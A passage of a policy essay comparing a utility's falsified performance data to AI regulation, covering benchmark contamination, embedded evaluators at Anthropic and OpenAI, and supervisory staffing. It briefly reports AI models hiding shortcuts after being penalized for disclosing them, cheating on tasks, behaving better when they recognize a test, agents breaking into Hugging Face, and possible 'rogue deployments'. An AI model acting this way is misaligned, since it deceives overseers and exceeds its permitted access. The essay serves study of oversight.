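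Edison found that at least 36 people in the planners' department had engaged in deliberate misconduct. The commission's staff found a larger problem, and the commission concluded that manipulation was pervasive in the department and that some managers had encouraged it. Edison denied that its managers had known about the false numbers. Edison also investigated its injury records without waiting for an allegation.

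In September 2008, five and a half years after the first letter, the commission ordered Edison to give up the following sums.

| | Refund to customers | Further claim given up |
|---|---|---|
| Customer satisfaction rewards | $28 million | $20 million |
| Worker safety rewards | $20 million | $15 million |
| Employee bonuses funded by customers | $32.7 million | None |

It also fined Edison $30 million, payable to the state. In its press release, the CPUC (2008) put the total at $146 million.

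This was less severe than it sounds, because Edison should never have received most of the money. A company that can collect $80.7 million through false data, and must return it and pay another $30 million if caught, expects to lose money only if it thinks the chance of being caught is above 73%. The commission could have imposed a fine of about $102 million, which would have lowered that threshold to 44%. It chose a smaller fine because Edison had cooperated so well, and because a heavy penalty might have led other companies to keep quiet. This is a reasonable compromise for a company that reports itself, but smaller fines make discovery by outsiders more important.

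The affair also left the commission with fewer regulatory tools. Under a settlement in the CPUC's *Decision Adopting the Performance-Based Ratemaking Phase 2 Settlement Agreement* (2009), Edison promised not to propose any new shareholder incentive for customer satisfaction or worker safety until the end of its 2015 rate-case cycle. Edison kept $8 million in rewards for 1997 to 2000 under the plan's third service incentive, which covered reliability.

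### How much the false data changed the scores

Edison admitted the misconduct but told regulators that it had done little harm, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Edison argues for lower fine*. One of its arguments was that in 2002 Maritz surveyed only 1.6% of the customer records it received, so a planner would have had to alter about 62 records to affect a single survey.

A correctly calculated satisfaction score can still be misleading if planners remove dissatisfied customers before the survey sample is drawn. Suppose 700 of a department's 1,000 customers are satisfied, and planners remove 60 of the dissatisfied ones. The satisfied share rises from 70% to 700 out of 940, or 74.5%, so a random sample of any size will overstate satisfaction by 4.5 percentage points on average. Since the department made up a quarter of Edison's score, the score would rise by about 1.1 points, worth roughly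 $2 million a year outside the neutral zone.

Edison had better evidence that the practices hadn't inflated its scores. A statistician compared the scores of planners known to have altered data with those of their colleagues and found no sign of an effect. A field test in 2006 found that telling customers about the survey beforehand didn't raise their ratings. Most importantly, scores didn't fall noticeably in 2004 and 2005, after the practices had stopped.

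The commission was not persuaded, because satisfaction had risen sharply in the late 1990s even though about half the planners had left and the rest had more work. It saw manipulation as the only reasonable explanation for the rise. It also pointed out that the field test used a single mild request by phone, whereas planners had often asked repeatedly and in person. Scores may have held up after 2003 because Edison had more planners, 296 in 2004 compared with 116 in 1997, and better service could have made up for the end of the cheating. The size of the effect remains uncertain, but a full refund was sensible, because otherwise a company could profit from making its own results impossible to check.

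### Cost cuts and slower service

The shortage of planners is also relevant to a common worry about performance-based regulation, that companies will save money at the expense of service. Edison offered its employees voluntary retirement during 1996, and its plan, which was meant to encourage lower operating costs, took effect on January 1, 1997. The commission estimated that the number of planners fell from about 250 to 116, and survey results for planning got worse in 1997. Edison then had to train new planners during a building boom.

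The commission did not find that the plan caused the retirements, though the timing is suggestive, since Edison had proposed a plan of this kind in 1993 and could have expected to benefit from lower costs. California was also preparing its utilities for competition, which gave Edison another reason to cut staff, and the boom would have strained even a full staff. The false surveys destroyed evidence that could have shown whether the cost incentives did harm. CPUC records an objection from TURN, a consumer group, that seven years of bad data had made it impossible to judge how the plan affected service quality.

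Comparisons of many companies are more informative than this one case. Ter-Martirosyan and Kwoka found that outages were shorter where service quality had its own incentive, which suggests that a regulator who rewards savings should protect quality separately.

Planners at Edison also spent time on improving the survey rating instead of on the connections customers were waiting for. One supervisor said that planners might bring up the survey with a customer as many as eight times during a project, and that customers were getting tired of it.

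### Selective reporting of AI results

An AI developer can mislead people with real test results by publishing only the best one. Suppose a model gives harmful responses in 1% of conversations, and the developer tests it five times on different samples of 10,000 conversations. The tests will find about 100 harmful responses on average, but the lowest count of the five will typically be about 88. Publishing only that count would make the model look 12% safer than it is. With 20 tests, the lowest count would typically be about 81.

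Choosing among methods can make an even larger difference. If OpenAI had published only the automated results for its 2025 update on sensitive conversations, and left out the smaller improvements that clinicians found, readers would have had too favorable a picture even though every figure was true.

A supervisor can prevent much of this by requiring the developer to register each test, including its sample size and scoring method, before running it, and then to report every result. This takes little effort, though it slows exploratory work, and the supervisor has to accept that staff will also run informal tests. An auditor could compare the registered tests with the developer's computing logs.

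### Training toward what the tests measure

Training toward a test is harder to define than false reporting, because developers are supposed to correct the faults that tests reveal. If a safeguard test shows that a model gives bad advice about overdoses, developers should train it to give better advice. Training toward a test becomes a problem when the model improves on the test's questions but not on similar questions from users, or when staff neglect everything the test leaves out. OpenAI's tests of GPT-4o before the April 2025 update looked good partly because none of them measured flattery.

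A supervisor can check whether a model has improved only on the published questions by testing it on new questions about the same subject. If the model handles 98% of the published questions properly and 97% of the new ones, the improvement is probably real. If it handles only 80% of the new ones properly, the published score has become misleading, whether or not anyone intended that.

Training can also hide a fault from the people trying to measure it. Google's October 2026 safety report on its Gemini 4 Argon model, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small experimental training run in which penalizing shortcuts that the model openly discussed increased the share it took without mentioning them. Under Edison's safety bonuses, injured workers similarly learned to keep quiet about their injuries. Google's run wasn't part of any production model, so the size of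 the effect may be different elsewhere, but the result is a good reason to be careful about rewarding a model based on what it admits.

Misreporting also makes good results harder to interpret. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. If that is right, it is a real improvement, but a supervisor would want to know whether the testers examined the models' actions or relied mainly on the models' own accounts of them.

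### How SWE-bench Verified wore out

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems taken from real bugs in 12 open-source projects. A model receives a description of the bug and the unrepaired code, and must write a fix that passes tests it can't see. OpenAI published the set in August 2024, after software engineers reviewed 1,699 problems from an earlier benchmark and removed unsuitable ones. Developers widely used it to show how well their models could program. OpenAI also tracks progress in this area under its Preparedness Framework, so a misleading score could affect safety decisions as well as advertising.

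The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the benchmark's coding problems were responsible. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports two faults in the benchmark.

Many of the tests were wrong. OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of 138 problems that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests required a detail that the description never mentioned, such as a particular name for a new function, and so rejected fixes that worked. Others checked for fixes to additional bugs that the description didn't mention. The 59.4% applies only to these harder problems, but even if all the others were sound, about 82 of the 500 problems, or 16%, were flawed.

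The models had also seen some of the answers. The problems and their solutions are public, and developers train models on large amounts of public code. OpenAI tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, and each could reproduce the original fix or exact problem details for some tasks. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description, while the best score had risen by only 30 problems in six months. Earlier models may have solved some of the same 31, so this doesn't show that the improvement was false, but exposure on that scale is enough to make the improvement meaningless.

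OpenAI concluded that higher scores on SWE-bench Verified increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had seen during training. It stopped reporting the scores and recommended that other developers do the same. OpenAI competes on these scores, so it isn't a neutral judge, but Epoch AI, an independent research group, also labels the benchmark flawed on its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

None of this shows that any developer deliberately trained a model on the answers. In one respect that is more worrying for a supervisor, because punishing dishonesty would not have prevented the problem. The benchmark was useful for about 18 months, so a supervisor that had written a limit based on it into a five-year plan would have been enforcing a meaningless number for most of the term.

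### Remedies and their costs

Independent data collection stops a company from calculating or altering its own score. Maritz's surveys show that the choice of whom to ask must also be independent. For a chatbot, the supervisor would need to draw its own random sample from all conversations, not from a set the developer had prepared. The main drawback is the loss of privacy, since outsiders would see what people had told the chatbot. Removing names helps, but people often identify themselves in other ways. Evaluators embedded at the developer could read the sample there without taking copies.

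Audits of raw records can catch false entries, and they require fairly few checks if falsification is common. If 5% of the entries in a log are false and an auditor can recognize them, checking about 60 at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one. If only 0.5% are false, the same chance requires checking about 600. But sampling the log can't detect missing entries. An auditor looking for Edison's unreported injuries would have had to start from clinic or payroll records and check whether each injury appeared in the log. An auditor of an AI model could similarly compare the number of stored conversations with the number in the billing system.

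A full investigation costs much more than checking a sample. The CPUC described its staff's work on Edison as "extensive, exhaustive, and expensive", and the settlement didn't require Edison to pay for it. Someone also has to act on what audits find. Edison's internal auditors had found missing injuries years before the scandal, but the company still claimed safety rewards. Audit findings about a regulated metric should therefore go directly to the supervisor, even though managers may then be less willing to commission audits.

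Undisclosed tests prevent developers from training models on the answers, whether by accident or on purpose. They are expensive because experts have to write the questions privately and often mark the answers too. Rotating the questions adds to the work. A supervisor that needs 500 new questions a week needs 25 full-time experts if each can write and check four a day. The supervisor also has to run a stored baseline model on each new set to keep the results comparable.

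Secrecy also makes a test's flaws harder to find. Three experts checked each problem in SWE-bench Verified before publication and still missed many flaws, which OpenAI could find later because it had the questions and tests. If a secret test unfairly fails a good model, the developer cannot demonstrate the mistake. A sensible compromise is to keep each test set secret while it is in use and publish it when it retires, so that outsiders can check past decisions.

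Whistleblower protection helps uncover fraud that looks normal in the official figures. Two anonymous letters led to the discovery of fraud that seven years of annual filings had not revealed. Yet in focus groups on ethics at Edison, 62% of employees said that fear of retaliation would keep them from reporting unethical behavior. A law for AI developers should protect people who report false test results as well as those who report an immediate danger, and should let them report directly to the supervisor. Edison's response to the first letter shows why an internal channel isn't enough. Some reports will be mistaken or malicious, so the supervisor has to investigate them without assuming that they are true. Rewards would bring in more valid reports, but also more mistaken or malicious ones. The commission paid none in the Edison case but said it might consider them in future plans.

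Balanced sets of metrics mainly prevent displaced effort. If a developer's score depends on both refusing dangerous requests and helping with legitimate ones, it gains little from a model that refuses everything. Adding metrics also brings more false alarms, more expense and more argument over how much each should count, and it doesn't protect against false data. Edison's plan was quite well balanced on paper, with a minimum satisfaction score for each of the four departments and a rule that canceled the rewards if too many customers gave very low ratings. But these safeguards used the same surveys as the rewards, so planners who kept unhappy customers out of the sample weakened all these safeguards.

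### Whether AI metrics are easier to protect

AI metrics are much easier to recheck than Edison's were. The commission could not go back to 1999 and survey the customers whom planners had left out. An AI supervisor can store a copy of each important version of a model, with its instructions and safeguards, and test it again years later. If a developer's reported score looks suspicious, outsiders can repeat the measurement under nearly the same conditions. Conversations also leave complete digital records if the developer keeps them, whereas a worker who bandages a cut may leave no record.

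In most other respects, AI metrics are harder to protect. Thousands of people outside the company notice a power outage, but users may not recognize a harmful AI response, and they can't see how often other people get one. Utility metrics also stay useful longer. Regulators still define outage minutes much as IEEE's 2004 guide did, while SWE-bench Verified lost its value in a year and a half. Finally, training changes a model in whatever way raises its score, whereas an electrical transformer doesn't change in response to how engineers measure outages.

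The most important difference may be the number of people involved. Dozens of Edison's employees had to alter phone numbers, and hundreds more could have heard about it, so there was a good chance that someone would eventually write a letter reporting it. At an AI company, a few people could choose which results to publish. If a model has learned a test's answers from public data, everyone at the company may be unaware of the problem.

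## Supervisors with continuous access

Edison's false surveys came to light because someone wrote two letters. Supervisors who work inside a company don't have to wait for a letter, because they can read its records, attend its meetings and question its staff every day. They might have helped with both of OpenAI's faulty updates. In April 2025 they could have heard about the testers' unease with the new GPT-4o. In January 2026 they could have compared GPT-5.2's settings with the planned ones and found the error in Extended thinking. Whether they could have acted on either problem would have depended on their powers.

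### Inspectors at power plants and banks

The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began stationing inspectors permanently at power plants in 1978, and has long kept at least two at each site. Federal rules require the plant's owner to give them free office space and "unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees". The owner must also make sure nobody announces an inspector's arrival unless the inspector asks. The inspectors walk through the control room, read the operators' logs, attend planning meetings and check a sample of the faults workers have reported.

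An inspector who finds a problem raises it with the plant's managers and reports it to the NRC's regional office. NRC staff grade significant findings green, white, yellow or red, according to how much the problem adds to the risk of an accident. They also grade performance indicators, such as the number of unplanned shutdowns. A plant with only green results gets the standard inspections. Worse results bring extra inspections, and in the worst case the NRC can order the plant to shut down. The metrics help the NRC decide where to send inspectors. Because AI metrics mislead so easily, this is probably a better use for them than paying rewards.

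Resident inspectors don't normally order a shutdown themselves. This division of labor seems sensible because the person who needs the staff's cooperation every day doesn't also make the most expensive decision.

Bank supervisors assign more people to each company. In 2014 the Federal Reserve had a team of 15 to 20 people for each of the eight largest American bank holding companies. These banks send daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly reports, and the supervisors spend most of their time reading them. They also meet the bank's managers regularly, ask how they reached particular decisions, and sometimes examine one subject in depth. Some agencies keep their examiners in the bank's offices, but British regulators generally don't, so access to information matters more than working on site.

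If examiners find a weakness, they usually send the bank a written demand to fix it. If the bank doesn't, the agency can issue a formal order, impose fines or restrict the bank's business. Most of this happens in secret, which encourages banks to be frank but makes it hard for the public to judge the examiners.

Both systems limit how long a supervisor stays with one company. The NRC has generally allowed seven years at a site, and bank supervisors often move after about five. A senior bank examiner must also wait a year before taking a job at a bank he or she supervised. Each time supervisors rotate, the newcomers have to learn how the company works. If that takes three months, a supervisor who stays five years spends 5% of the time learning, and one who stays two years spends 12.5%.

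### Seeing a problem without stopping it

Continuous access has failed in both industries. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a large cavity in the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin liner to hold back the pressure. The damage had built up over years while resident inspectors worked at the plant. The NRC had suspected a related problem the previous autumn and drafted an order to shut the plant by the end of 2001, but then let the plant run until February. The NRC's inspector general later concluded that wanting to spare the owner expense had heavily influenced the delay.

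More access would not have helped supervisors much at Silicon Valley Bank, because they noticed many of the bank's weaknesses but didn't act forcefully enough. When the bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks.

A demand with a deadline several months away is nearly useless for a product that changes weekly. An AI supervisor could instead attach an automatic consequence to each finding. For example, a developer that hasn't fixed a serious fault within two weeks could lose permission to release any update that affects the same behavior, except a repair. The consequence would apply unless the supervisor deliberately decided to be lenient.

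### The agreements at Anthropic and OpenAI

AI developers have recently begun to admit outsiders on a similar basis. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" and cited bank supervision as a precedent (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). Sam Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why testing the finished model isn't enough. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during development, so a test of the final version could not have caught the break-in. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures as much as on the model, such as whether its monitors cover every internal use. And a model that recognizes a test may behave better than usual.

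On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had started giving this access to a team from METR. The team's six members have company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). They can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment staff, 春夏冬 reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026).

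A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors. Two of them have published fairly detailed terms: Apollo Research in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes further terms for Apollo and the other two assessors.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
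|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks, from early December |
| Subject | The company's risks | Whether models try to undermine human control | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's risk staff | Selected models, training data and monitoring systems | A handful of models, with selected tests and transcripts |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Two reports | One report, with no results on internal-only models |
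| Redaction | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can request them for confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavorable | OpenAI can request them for non-public information |
| Power to stop a release | None announced | None announced | None announced |

METR has a separate agreement with OpenAI to look for misbehavior in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures OpenAI's own monitors may have missed. Goodfire, the fourth assessor, studies what happens inside models and will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, though useful.

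OpenAI's terms fall well short of employee-like access, and Transluce acknowledges that this is true of the terms it received. A six-week project is closer to an ordinary review than to continuous supervision, although Transluce and OpenAI intend to arrange a broader project in early 2027. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), safety researcher Sydney Von Arx objects that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. Banks, by contrast, must keep business conversations on company systems, where supervisors can examine them later.

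The rules on conversations may be the most damaging restriction. If an OpenAI employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion. Someone like Edison's anonymous letter writer would probably stay silent under this rule. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

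Some of the terms are good, and other developers could copy them. Transluce will report which access requests OpenAI declined and how those refusals affected its conclusions. It will also give its complete findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so somebody outside management will see the parts the public can't. Apollo can say publicly when OpenAI has refused to confirm something.

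The US government has also asked for outside auditors, through the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed on September 29. Anthropic, a signatory, says the companies pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. OpenAI says its embedded assessments fulfill its commitments under the Accord, and Mowshowitz finds this claim plausible. Without common standards for such work, a company could probably meet the pledge with a fairly narrow arrangement.

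None of these arrangements, as announced, lets an outsider delay an update. A supervisor could have limited power to do this without reviewing every update beforehand. For example, resident staff could hold an update for three days, after which a senior official would have to extend or lift the hold. If staff held one in 20 weekly updates, the holds would delay each developer by about eight days a year in total. A hold would have given staff time to look into the complaints about GPT-4o's tone.

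### What access revealed at Anthropic

METR published findings about Anthropic in October and November 2026, based on different amounts of access. In October's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied only on the internal version of Anthropic's August report and didn't have the new employee-like access. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review, but did neither.

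Even the internal report led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, because it included examples missing from the public version. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models low as of July, but they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They thought the risk was low mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and gave less credit to safeguards and alignment training. If they are right about the reason, the conclusion that risk is low could become outdated within months, since abilities are growing quickly.

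In November, METR had much deeper access and studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic stated in its public report that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

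A gap between 1.97 and 2 hardly matters by itself, but a reader of the public report might have thought the company was comfortably below 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A supervisor needs this sort of information before the next reset, and published scores would not have provided it.

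The access didn't settle how to interpret the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that much of it could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that researchers at both organizations remained quite uncertain. Outsiders can't easily form their own view, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company had a legitimate reason, which was to avoid helping other developers, but the redactions mean the public has to trust METR.

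METR has given some grounds for that trust by doing things that an evaluator who only wanted to please Anthropic probably would not have done. In May, METR (2026) said publicly that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. According to METR's list of updates, a staff member also spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

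### Closeness to the company

Regulatory capture happens when supervisors come to serve the companies they oversee at the public's expense. Some supervisors hope for a well-paid job at the company later. Others spend so much time with its staff that they begin to see problems as the staff do. Both are more likely under continuous supervision than under occasional inspection. Continuous supervision also leaves supervisors more discretion, which makes leniency harder to notice.

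Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Each company could withdraw without the public learning of it. METR acknowledges that its need for good working relationships influenced this rule and how hard it resisted redactions. It also sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. Each choice may have been reasonable, but a bank examiner doesn't depend on the bank's goodwill for future access.

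Gyges goes further and argues that METR can't be a meaningful check on Anthropic, because it is too small, is too close to the company's staff and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR discloses strong social ties between some of its staff and employees of AI companies. Gyges notes that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would usually have a conflict of interest. The criticism of METR's authority is hard to answer, but calling the arrangement meaningless seems too strong after the November review, in which METR told the public that Anthropic might already have crossed a threshold.

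Evaluators can also depend on developers for money. Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company or depend on it financially. Yet *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, while saying that pooled or government funding would be better. Transluce has declined payment for its pilot at OpenAI, apart from computing power, equipment and workspace. For regular supervision, it would be better to fund evaluators through a compulsory levy on developers and have a public body choose them, so that developers couldn't replace an evaluator who annoyed them.

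Rotating supervisors among AI developers would reduce social closeness, but supervisors would know one company's secrets when they moved to its rival. Bank supervisors manage the same problem with strict confidentiality rules. Other partial remedies are a waiting period before supervisors can join a developer, a second team to check the first team's conclusions, and examinations of the same subject at several companies at once. Governments can also divide the work between agencies, as California did when it set up a separate wildfire regulator for its utilities.

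### Supervising companies instead of models

Standing access makes most sense if the law applies to the developer as a whole. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue for this kind of law in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*. It would cover companies that spend more than a set amount a year on AI research or computing power, and many of its rules would govern a developer's procedures and activities. Financial services and insurance, whose products also change quickly, are already regulated this way.

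Part of the argument is that rules based on a model's training compute are hard to write. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include compute used to make artificial training data, compute used in failed runs, or compute used by a model that keeps learning after release. Different states could answer differently, and developers could design models to stay just under the limit. OpenAI's o1-mini was far smaller than other frontier models but beat many of them at mathematics and coding, and it would almost certainly have fallen below the threshold California proposed in 2024.

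Continuous access suits frequent updates because the supervisor doesn't have to decide whether each update is legally a new model. The developer remains covered and must continue to keep logs, test updates and answer questions. Supervisors can also examine risks outside public releases, which a review of a product on sale would not cover. For example, METR assessed the four companies and concluded that their internal AI agents could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", running without human knowledge or permission, though not highly robust ones.

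The main objection is that danger doesn't always rise with spending. A small company could retrain a powerful model that someone else has published, or find a much cheaper method, and a spending threshold would miss it. A good record on procedures may also distract supervisors from one dangerous model. Ball and Ramakrishnan would keep rules for models and uses but rely on them less. A sensible law might cover large developers by spending and let the supervisor add a smaller company if tests showed its model had dangerous abilities.

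### Who should do the supervising

A public agency has the best claim to legal powers. It can demand documents, punish lies and stop a release, and voters can hold the government responsible for the agency's mistakes. It may struggle to hire the people who best understand frontier models, since they can earn far more by building them. Britain has recruited such people for its AI Security Institute, but the institute mostly tests models and doesn't supervise companies week by week.

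In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball proposes that the government license private bodies to certify developers. Developers could choose whether to take part, and those that did would get protection from certain lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Ball prefers this to a single central regulator because an agency with authority over every frontier model would have great influence over a technology that much of the economy uses. Politicians could abuse that influence, the largest companies could capture the agency, and its early ideas about safety might become rigid rules.

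The concern about concentrated power is serious, but the remedy gives up some of the deterrence that lawsuits provide. A voluntary system may also miss the developer that most needs supervision. And if several private bodies compete for the same few customers, they may compete by being lenient. Credit rating agencies, paid by the issuers of the securities they rated, gave top ratings to many mortgage securities that collapsed in the 2008 financial crisis.

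Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed a compulsory version, the kind of regulatory market that Bova and colleagues modeled. Each developer would have to buy supervision from a government-licensed private regulator of its choice, and the regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods. The government would apply performance-based regulation to the regulators themselves. It would set the outcomes they must achieve, and a regulator whose developers missed those targets could lose its license.

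Using private regulators would bring in expertise from outside government and allow experiments with different methods, but it depends on the government being able to measure the outcomes. The government could probably check how quickly developers detect and reverse faulty updates. It would be harder to judge how well a regulator prevents a catastrophe that may happen once in decades, because even a careless regulator could have a perfect record for years. The government would also have to pay regulators in a way that keeps them alert when no problems are visible.

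The third possibility is an industry body under public supervision. American stockbrokers must generally belong to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organization that writes rules, monitors trading automatically and disciplines members. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a public agency, approves its rules and can review its decisions. Nuclear operators set up their own body after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. To inspect each plant, it sends experienced staff from other plants, which eases the shortage of experts.

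Nuclear operators have an unusually strong reason to correct one another, because a serious accident at one plant could lead the government to close the rest. AI developers may also suffer from a rival's disaster, but they compete more directly for customers, and few would let a rival's engineers read their training code. The largest developers might also write rules that newcomers couldn't afford to follow. An industry body could still be useful for collecting incident reports and agreeing on common tests.

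A mix of public and private oversight looks best for weekly updates. A public agency would hold the legal powers, keep a small resident staff, and hire private evaluators for much of the testing. The resident staff need to understand the evidence well enough to challenge it, but they don't need to invent every test.

### Staffing for five developers

This rough estimate of how many people such a system might need assumes five developers, each making one update a week, or 260 updates a year. It also assumes that each member of staff works 220 days a year, and that automated reviewers read nearly all the sampled conversations while people check the doubtful ones. The other assumptions are in the table.

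| Task | Assumption | Full-time staff |
|---|---|---|
| Classify every update | Two working days each | 2.4 |
| Test selected updates | One update in five, 20 working days each | 4.7 |
| Full reviews | Three a year per developer, six people for six weeks | 12.3 |
| Resident staff | Four at each developer | 20 |
| Shared tests, tools and comparisons | One central team | 12 |
| Security, law and management | A quarter of the above | 12.9 |
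| Total | | about 64 |

That is about 13 people per developer, slightly fewer than the Federal Reserve had for each of the largest banks in 2014. The total is close to the 68 permanent staff of Hawaii's utility commission. If the supervisor had to fully review every update instead, it would need about 300 people, and each report would still take six weeks.

The staffing estimate is less sensitive to the number of updates than to the amount of work that can't be automated. If each developer made five updates a week, the total would rise from about 64 people to only 100, because the resident staff, full reviews and central team would stay the same size. Writing 500 secret test questions a week, which can't be automated, would take 25 experts, more than twice the size of the central team.

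Money is unlikely to be the main obstacle. At $500,000 per person, including overheads, 64 people would cost $32 million a year. METR raised funding commitments of around $71 million in six months, enough for about two years. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years. Finding 64 people who understand frontier models and don't expect to work for a developer soon would be harder, and if a quarter left each year, the supervisor would have to replace 16 people a year.

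Each additional person with access also gives thieves another possible way in. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of the keys it uses to access public models and had later probed its public systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. Supervisors can reduce this risk by examining the most sensitive material only on the developer's premises and equipment.

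## Rare catastrophes and the California wildfire record

The most serious objection to regulating AI by outcomes is that even supervisors who work inside a developer will find little to measure if the harm they fear most has never happened. If a regulator judges a utility by its outage minutes, a bad year leaves customers without power for some evenings, and the regulator can change the terms. If the outcome is a catastrophe, the measurement comes too late for the victims, and a run of good years beforehand proves little about the risk.

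California's power companies pose the same problem, because they can go for years without starting a deadly wildfire and then start one that destroys a town. The state has responded with safety plans, certificates and a separate safety agency, on top of its ordinary rate cases.

### How little a clean record proves

Suppose half of a country's power companies are careful and have a 1% chance each year of starting a catastrophic fire, while the other half are careless and have a 5% chance. A regulator watches one company for ten years, or two five-year plans, and sees no catastrophe. A careful company has a 90% chance of such a record (0.99¹⁰), and a careless one has a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰). The chance that this company is careless is therefore

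0.60 ÷ (0.60 + 0.90) = 40%

The chance that the company is careless was 50% at the start, so the regulator has learned very little from ten years of good results. If the regulator paid a bonus for ten clean years, 60% of careless companies would collect it. By the 3/n rule, the regulator would need about 300 clean years to be 95% confident that a company's yearly chance of a fire is below 1%. A fire in the first year would be much more informative, raising the chance that the company is careless to 83%, but the regulator would get that evidence only after the town had burned. An AI developer's clean record is even weaker evidence, because most of it comes from models the developer has since replaced.

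Reliability metrics are poor measures of wildfire risk. A fire affects SAIDI only through the outages that come with it, and regulators often exclude the worst days from the calculation. Those tend to be the windy days when power lines start the most destructive fires.

The index can also penalize a safety measure, as in Hawaii after the Maui fires. In July 2021, Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) changed the settings on 11,500 miles of line to cut power faster after a fault. According to the California State Auditor's *Electrical System Safety* (2022), PG&E reported about 46% fewer ignitions in dangerous areas than its average for the previous three years. The same settings caused nearly 600 unplanned outages, which affected more than 650,000 customers and lasted over 17 hours on average.

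### Fires from power lines

Three private companies, PG&E, Southern California Edison and San Diego Gas & Electric, supply electricity to most of California. Electrical equipment starts only about a tenth of the state's wildfires, according to figures from Cal Fire, the state fire agency, cited by the California State Auditor. But the wind that blows a branch onto a wire also spreads the fire.

| Year | Fires from electrical power | Share of all fires | Acres they burned | Share of all acres burned |
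|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 270 | 10% | 3,000 | 1% |
| 2017 | 408 | 12% | 250,000 | 54% |
| 2018 | 297 | 8% | 247,000 | 23% |
| 2019 | 304 | 10% | 84,000 | 65% |
| 2020 | 335 | 10% | 59,000 | 4% |

The year with the most fires had about 1.5 times as many as the year with the fewest, but the area burned varied more than eightyfold. A regulator who judged the companies by acres burned would have praised them for 2016, just before two terrible years, and would have seen an improvement from 2019 to 2020 even though the number of fires rose.

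The number of acres burned doesn't reliably indicate the number of deaths, either. In November 2018 a faulty PG&E line started the Camp Fire, which killed more than 80 people and burned down most of the town of Paradise. A state investigation found that PG&E, which was bankrupt by then, had not properly inspected and replaced its lines, according to KFF Health News' *California State Investigation Reveals PG&E Failed To Maintain Transmission Lines For Years* (2019). Power lines also caused two of the ten largest fires on record in California, the Thomas Fire of 2017 and the Dixie Fire of 2021.

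In January 2025, after several years of new rules, the Eaton Fire killed 19 people near Los Angeles and destroyed or damaged more than 9,000 homes and businesses. ABC News' *Southern California Edison equipment blamed for 2025 Eaton Fire in Los Angeles* (2026) reports the official finding, reached after 18 months, that electricity arced on an out-of-service Edison tower and something burning fell into the dry brush below.

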